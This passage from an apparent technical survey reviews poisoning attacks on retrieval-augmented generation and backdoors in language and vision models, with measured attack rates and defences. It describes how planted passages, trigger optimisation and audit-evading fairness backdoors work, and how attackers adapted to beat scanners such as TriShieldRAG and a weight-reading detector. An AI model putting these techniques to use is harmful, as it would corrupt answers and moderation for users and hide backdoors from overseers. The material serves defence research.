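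This attack can work without access to the retriever, a major advantage over BadRAG. But the attacker must predict the question, and targeting 100 questions takes 500 texts. BadRAG's ten passages cover any question that mentions the topic, and they can influence open-ended answers as well as single facts.

Xue and colleagues also argue that an attack like PoisonedRAG fails if the user phrases the question differently. Later evidence from Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) contradicts this. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, they had a language model reword each question before retrieval, and PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed at 62%. A reworded question has nearly the same meaning and so nearly the same vector.

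### How well the attacks work in later tests

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 poisoning attacks under the same conditions, using Contriever, GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages per question. BadRAG did much worse than in its original paper. Its refusal attack succeeded on 35% of targeted questions from Natural Questions, 6% from MS MARCO and none from SQuAD. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62%, 81% and 91%, respectively.

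Most of BadRAG's decline seems to come from the benchmark's use of a different similarity measure. Xue and colleagues used the dot product, which increases with both the length of a passage's vector and how closely its direction matches the question's. The benchmark used cosine similarity, which ignores length. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product, BadRAG's success rose to 81% on Natural Questions and 72% on MS MARCO. Xue and colleagues claim that their passages do not rely on unusually long vectors, but this result suggests that length matters a good deal. The benchmark's SQuAD collection was also more than 200 times larger than the one in the BadRAG paper, which may have contributed to BadRAG's failure on SQuAD.

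A system owner can therefore weaken BadRAG by changing one setting, but PoisonedRAG remains dangerous after the same change. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) note that many attacks still need white-box access and that it is unclear how well they transfer to systems the attacker can't inspect. BadRAG has this limitation because the attacker must know both the retriever and how it compares vectors.

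Correct information in the collection also helps defend against these attacks. Zhang and colleagues added texts supporting the right answer to each targeted question. PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with five such texts per question, and to 3% with thirty. BadRAG's fell to 1% with either number. However, these texts were unusually helpful because each began with the exact question, as PoisonedRAG's own texts do, and a real owner doesn't know which questions an attacker will choose. The result is more relevant to well-covered subjects, where many sources already repeat the correct answer, than to obscure ones.

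CorruptRAG, one of the more resilient attacks, is designed to make each planted text effective by itself, for instance by presenting the correct answer as out of date. Its stronger version succeeded 88% of the time on the original Natural Questions collection, 50% with five correct texts added, and 20% with thirty.

More capable models did not remove the problem in these tests, and they can help an attacker write the poisoned texts. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG's success rose from 62% to 84%. It stayed at 84% when GPT-4.1 also answered the questions. BadRAG's results ranged from 27% for GPT-4.1-mini to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30%, was among the more resistant models, although Claude 3 Opus had been the most vulnerable in the original paper. The link that Xue and colleagues drew between stronger safety training and more refusals may not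 hold for later models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### Defences against planted passages

Xue and colleagues propose a defence that hides each word of a question in turn and checks how much the question's similarity to the retrieved passage falls. A planted passage's similarity to the question depends heavily on the trigger, so hiding it should cause a large drop. This worked for one-token triggers. For a two-token trigger, the defender has to hide pairs of tokens, and a ten-token question has 45 pairs. The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is, and hiding more tokens makes clean questions look suspicious too. False alarms seem especially likely for natural questions on a topic, since hiding "TikTok" in a question about TikTok would remove most of its meaning.

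Checking the retrieved passages has worked poorly. BadRAG's meaningless string is short compared with the readable text after it, so the whole passage looks fluent enough to pass. In the benchmark, filters for unnatural text and for unusually long vectors made almost no difference to any of the attacks. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages to find suspicious ones and also uses the model's own knowledge. It cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG to 5% and of BadRAG to 1% on Natural Questions, but it often threw out every retrieved passage, even when all were harmless, and in many settings it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

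Combining several checks does not necessarily help. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks retrieved ones by trustworthiness, and has three language models from different companies vote on the answer. The defence reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. But when the attacker adapted by removing the copied question from each text and adding a plausible title, all 500 poisoned documents passed the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence.

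The later checks failed because they relied on the same poisoned evidence. Three models that read the same false passages tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that their answer is correct. In one test the models agreed 96% of the time while the attack succeeded on almost every question. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the defence to hold until half of the retrieved documents were poisoned, but on Natural Questions it held only until about 21% were poisoned.

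A more promising approach gets a separate answer from each document and compares the answers. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, choose which documents to keep by minimising

*E* = Σ [ *y*ᵢ*F*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ)*S*ᵢ ] + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if the system keeps document *i* and 0 if it drops it. *S*ᵢ measures the support for the document's answer, and *F*ᵢ measures how much other well-supported answers contradict it. *M*ᵢⱼ is the penalty for keeping only one of two documents that agree. Suppose two documents agree, each with *S* = 0.5 and *F* = 0.1, and a third contradicts them, with *S* = 0.1 and *F* = 0.9. The total penalty is 0.3 for keeping only the two that agree, and 1.1 for either keeping or dropping all three. The system also weighs its previous answer against new evidence, so that one bad batch of search results is less likely to overturn it.

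Chen and colleagues tested the RADAR defense on 500 questions whose correct answers changed over time, with 50 web pages per search. When the top-ranked page was poisoned, an undefended system gave the attacker's answer 53.2% of the time and the correct one 25.7%. With RADAR, the figures were 17.5% and 63.6%. Without an attack, RADAR's accuracy was 74.0%, slightly higher than the undefended system's 70.8%.

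Some defences also have a mathematical guarantee. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms many small subsets of the retrieved texts and looks for a point in vector space that lies close to more than half of them. If most subsets contain no poison, the poisoned texts can move this point only by a limited amount. Ten texts form 45 subsets of two. Two poisoned texts leave 28 clean subsets, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. On MS MARCO with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, attack success was 1% and accuracy was 71%.

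The guarantee depends on clean passages outnumbering poisoned ones by a wide margin, which an attacker can prevent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, nearly all of the five passages retrieved under PoisonedRAG were poisoned. Retrieving more passages would help only if the collection had enough clean ones on the subject.

BadRAG's slanted answers pose a different problem for defences that look for contradictions. TriShieldRAG and RADAR are designed to catch false claims, but an attacker can plant accurate, one-sided articles that may all agree with one another. To defend against this, a system would have to notice which facts or viewpoints are missing from the retrieved documents.

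## Backdoors in model weights, and defences

An owner who finds a bad prompt or document can delete it, but a backdoor in the weights is harder to remove because training mixes it in with everything else the model has learned. The attacker may not need access to the model. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) assumes an attacker who alters part of a public dataset and waits for someone to train on it.

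### A bias that appears only with the trigger

BadFair's main example is a filter for toxic comments. The attacker wants the filter to pass toxic comments about Jewish people when they contain trigger words, but still catch toxic comments about other groups. Without the trigger, the filter should be accurate and treat all groups alike.

Xue and colleagues first added the trigger only to comments about the target group and labelled those comments "non-toxic". The model learned to associate the trigger with the label regardless of the group. Attack success was 97.6% for the target group and 97.4% for other groups. They then added the same trigger to comments about other groups, but kept the correct labels. Attack success fell to 24.4% for those groups. It also fell to 79.5% for the target group, because the trigger had become a less reliable sign of the label.

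The last step is to choose better trigger words. The attacker trains a stand-in model and uses its gradients to replace the words one at a time, minimising

*L*₁ + *λL*₂

Here *L*₁ is the error in giving triggered target-group comments the attacker's label, *L*₂ is the error in giving other triggered comments their correct label, and *λ* balances the two. With a three-token trigger and RoBERTa as both the filter and the stand-in, attack success rose to 91.1% for the target group and fell to 21.8% for the others. When the stand-in was XLNet, success for the target group was 84.8%.

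The RoBERTa filter's clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.4%. Xue and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 88.7% and an accuracy loss of 1.2 points across all their tests.

A fairness audit compares a model's results for different groups on ordinary test data, which doesn't contain the trigger. On such data, the accuracy gap between groups was 2.7 points for a clean model and 3.2 for the backdoored one, so an auditor would see little difference. When the inputs contained the trigger, the backdoored model's gap rose to 45.5 points. An earlier attack, which changed the target group's labels, left a gap of 75.8 points on ordinary data and would fail the audit.

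BadFair also evaded two backdoor scanners, PICCOLO and DBS, which look for words that push a whole class of inputs towards one label. PICCOLO caught 6 of 50 BadFair models and DBS caught 9, whereas each caught at least 45 of 50 models with more ordinary backdoors. Xue and colleagues then made PICCOLO search each group separately, and it classified 14 of 20 models correctly, compared with an average of 10 for guessing. This version requires the defender to know which groups to check.

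BadFair's benefit to an attacker is mostly concealment. Someone who only wants hateful comments about Jewish people to pass the filter could use an ordinary backdoor, which succeeded 98.1% of the time. BadFair's main tests altered 15% of the training data, or about 27,000 comments. When only 1% was altered, the attack still succeeded on 82.2% of the target group, but it also affected 42.3% of the others.

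### Cleaning an image encoder without labels

Neural Cleanse is an older scanner for image classifiers. For each class, it finds the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign other pictures to that class. Most classes need a large patch, so a class that needs only a tiny one is probably the target of a backdoor. The method doesn't work directly on an image encoder, which outputs vectors and has no classes.

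Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, use clusters instead of classes. The defender runs a sample of unlabelled pictures through the encoder and groups pictures with similar vectors. The grouping method needs the number of clusters in advance, so the defender tries many numbers and scores the results. For each picture, the score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to other pictures in the same cluster and *b* is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A picture with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 scores 0.75, a good fit. The defender plots the average score against the number of clusters and picks the point where the curve bends most. On a dataset with 100 classes, noise made the standard version of this method choose 20. Zheng and colleagues averaged each score with its neighbours and got 100, which raised detection accuracy by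 30 points.

The defender then reconstructs a possible trigger for each cluster. A mask *m* determines where a pattern *Δ* covers a picture *x*, giving the altered picture *x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mΔ*. The defender adjusts the mask and pattern to minimise

*L* = −cos( *f*(*t*), *f*(*x*′) ) + *λ*|*m*|

Here *f* is the encoder, *t* is a picture from the cluster, and *x* is a picture from a different cluster. The first term makes the two vectors point in similar directions, and the second keeps the mask small. Some attacks spread a faint pattern over the whole picture, so the defender runs a second search that penalises the pattern's strength instead of its size.

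An encoder counts as backdoored if one trigger is much smaller or fainter than the rest. The test divides each trigger's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances, and flags small triggers that score above 2. Suppose five clusters need triggers of 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 100 and the median distance from that is 10, so the smallest trigger scores 80 / 14.8, or about 5.4.

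The defender removes the backdoor by copying the encoder and retraining only the copy. The original processes a clean picture, while the copy processes another version of it, with a reconstructed trigger added half the time. Training moves the copy's vector towards the original's, which teaches the copy to ignore the trigger.

Zheng and colleagues' scanner correctly classified 81.3% of 1,200 encoders, half of which were backdoored. Their detailed results imply that it caught 75% of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean ones. If 10 out of 1,000 public encoders had backdoors, a scanner with these rates would flag seven or eight of them, along with about 120 clean ones.

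Cleaning worked better than detection, but only encoders flagged by the scan are cleaned. On the 100-class image set, average attack success fell from about 38% to 0.3%, and accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.9 points. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set with ten classes, attack success fell below 2%.

The method targets attacks that poison the training images, and doesn't cover attackers who control the training, as in Xue's ESTAS. The defender's images can in principle come from elsewhere, but the tests used a sample equal to 10% of the training set. With a 5% sample, detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to 71%.

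The defender also needs the encoder's weights, which rules out encoders offered only as an online service, as Liu, Wang and Jia (2025) note in *TrojanDec*. They instead check each incoming picture by covering different parts of it with random blocks. Covering the trigger changes the picture's vector sharply, while covering other parts usually changes it little, so a triggered picture produces two distinct sets of similarity scores.

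SSL-Cleanse does not cover language models, because it finds triggers by making small adjustments to pixels, which isn't possible with words.

### A guarantee against short triggers

*CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) aims to defend text classifiers by ensuring that no small set of words can change their answers. It does not try to find the trigger. This addresses a weakness in TrojLLM's token-removal defence, which leaves the trigger working.

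The system makes many copies of a text, hides a random 70% of the words in each, labels each copy, and takes the most common label. If a copy hides the whole trigger, it is identical to the clean text with the same words hidden, so its label can't change. Suppose an attacker changes one word in a 20-word review, and each copy shows six words. The changed word appears in 30% of copies, so it can change at most 30% of the labels. If more than 80% of the copies originally had the correct label, more than half still will, whatever word the attacker chose.

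The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same if the attacker changes no more than a stated number of words. The system estimates the vote shares from about 1,000 random copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even when the guarantee holds, the original label may be incorrect.

Longer triggers require the system to hide a larger share of words. If it hides each word with probability *p*, it hides all *r* trigger words with probability *p*^*r*. Lou and colleagues want this to exceed 50%, which requires *p* to be above 50% for one word, 71% for two and 79% for three. At the 70% they used, a three-word trigger is completely hidden in only 34% of copies.

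Masking so many words also hurts accuracy, so Lou and colleagues search for prompts that work well on masked text. Their search closely resembles TrojLLM's and uses the same small language model and reward weights. One reward is for correct answers on masked text. Another is for label probabilities on masked text that match those an ordinary prompt produces on the full text. The defence then combines the predictions from the five best prompts by vote.

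The table shows results against TrojLLM on the SST-2 film reviews.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 91.9% | 53.8% |
| Random masking | 70.5% or 80.9% | 85.3% | 56.8% |
| Masking and prompt search, first reward only | 81.9% | 47.3% | 76.8% |
| Masking and prompt search, both rewards | 84.9% | 63.9% | 66.6% |
| Full method, with five prompts | 85.7% | 50.6% | 73.0% |

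The paper gives two accuracy figures for random masking. The full method lowered clean accuracy by seven points. The accuracy figures suggest that attack success counts only reviews whose label the attacker wants to change, in which case the trigger still flipped about half of them. The simpler search with one reward resisted the attack slightly better but had lower clean accuracy.

The results on AG's News are harder to interpret. The defence cut attack success from 94.5% to 18.8%, but accuracy with the trigger was about 79% both before and after. If the trigger moved 94.5% of articles to the same one of four topics, accuracy without the defence should have been far below 79%.

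Lou and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of 58.1%, which is the share of texts that the system both labels correctly and can certify. Certifying one sentence takes about eight seconds. The guarantee doesn't help much against triggers that involve many words at once, such as a topic or sentence structure.

### How little training data an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Attacks on large language models may therefore be more practical than BadFair's poisoning rates suggest. Those rates are percentages, and even one per cent of the text used to train such a model would be an enormous amount to plant. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing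 Institute.

They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 such documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

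The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results make poisoning by outsiders more plausible, since one person could create 250 web pages. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German.

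ProAttack, an attack on fine-tuning data described in Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, sometimes needed even fewer examples, as few as six. The attacker puts one prompt on some examples from the target class and a different prompt on all the others. The model learns to associate the first prompt with the target class. Every label is correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

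The ProAttack paper suggests restricted fine-tuning with LoRA as a defence. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which limits the model's capacity to learn the backdoor. It lowered attack success substantially with little loss of accuracy. But the protection weakens as the number of trainable weights grows, and the right number depends on the task. The defence was designed for attacks that use correctly labelled data, and the paper says its effect on mislabelled data needs more study.

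There is reason to doubt that it would work in general. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes tests on backdoored models, some of them fine-tuned with LoRA.

### Finding backdoors in language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that implanted the backdoor. Prompting a model with the formatting markers that normally surround chat messages can make it reproduce parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the output, picks out suspicious strings and tests them on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't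 need to recover the trigger exactly.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft warns that the scanner needs the model's weights and works less well when the backdoor's output varies.

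Topic triggers may also be hard to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor.

Another scanner, BAIT, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a possible target sentence and checks whether the model completes the sentence with unusually high probability. BAIT won both language-model rounds of the TrojAI programme, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). BAIT assumes the attacker wants a fixed sequence of words, so it seems poorly suited to a backdoor that only changes the tone of an answer.

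In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger, but they found other strings that got past the models' safety training, much as entrants did in the 2023 trojan-detection competition.

Trying about 24,000 tokens one by one worked better. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers always included the trigger among the candidates and put it in the position used during training. The defender also had to know what harmful behaviour to look for. Some models were so easy to mislead that no trigger stood out. For one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

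Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false candidates by measuring how each one affected the link between the input and the weights responsible for a behaviour such as refusing. Planted triggers weakened that link more than other misleading strings did. The team also found that a backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. A defender might therefore find a topic backdoor without guessing the exact topic.

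A scanner that does well on ordinary backdoors can still fail once attackers know how it works. The scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model, for all 14 backdoors tested on two small models. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the scanner reads and filled those layers with other changes, the scanner failed on all 16 models. In eight of them, the attacker filled the layers with random noise, and the attack still succeeded in all eight.

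### Removing them

A defender who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. When they removed half the attention heads, the success rate of backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. Their success rate fell from 46% to 26% when half the network was removed, but rose to between 61% and 81% when 90% was removed and the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

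Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Microsoft cites earlier Anthropic work in which several forms of it failed to do so. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model to resist it. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger.

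A more precise approach would switch off only the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Disabling other features, which carry information between layers, could suppress the switch.
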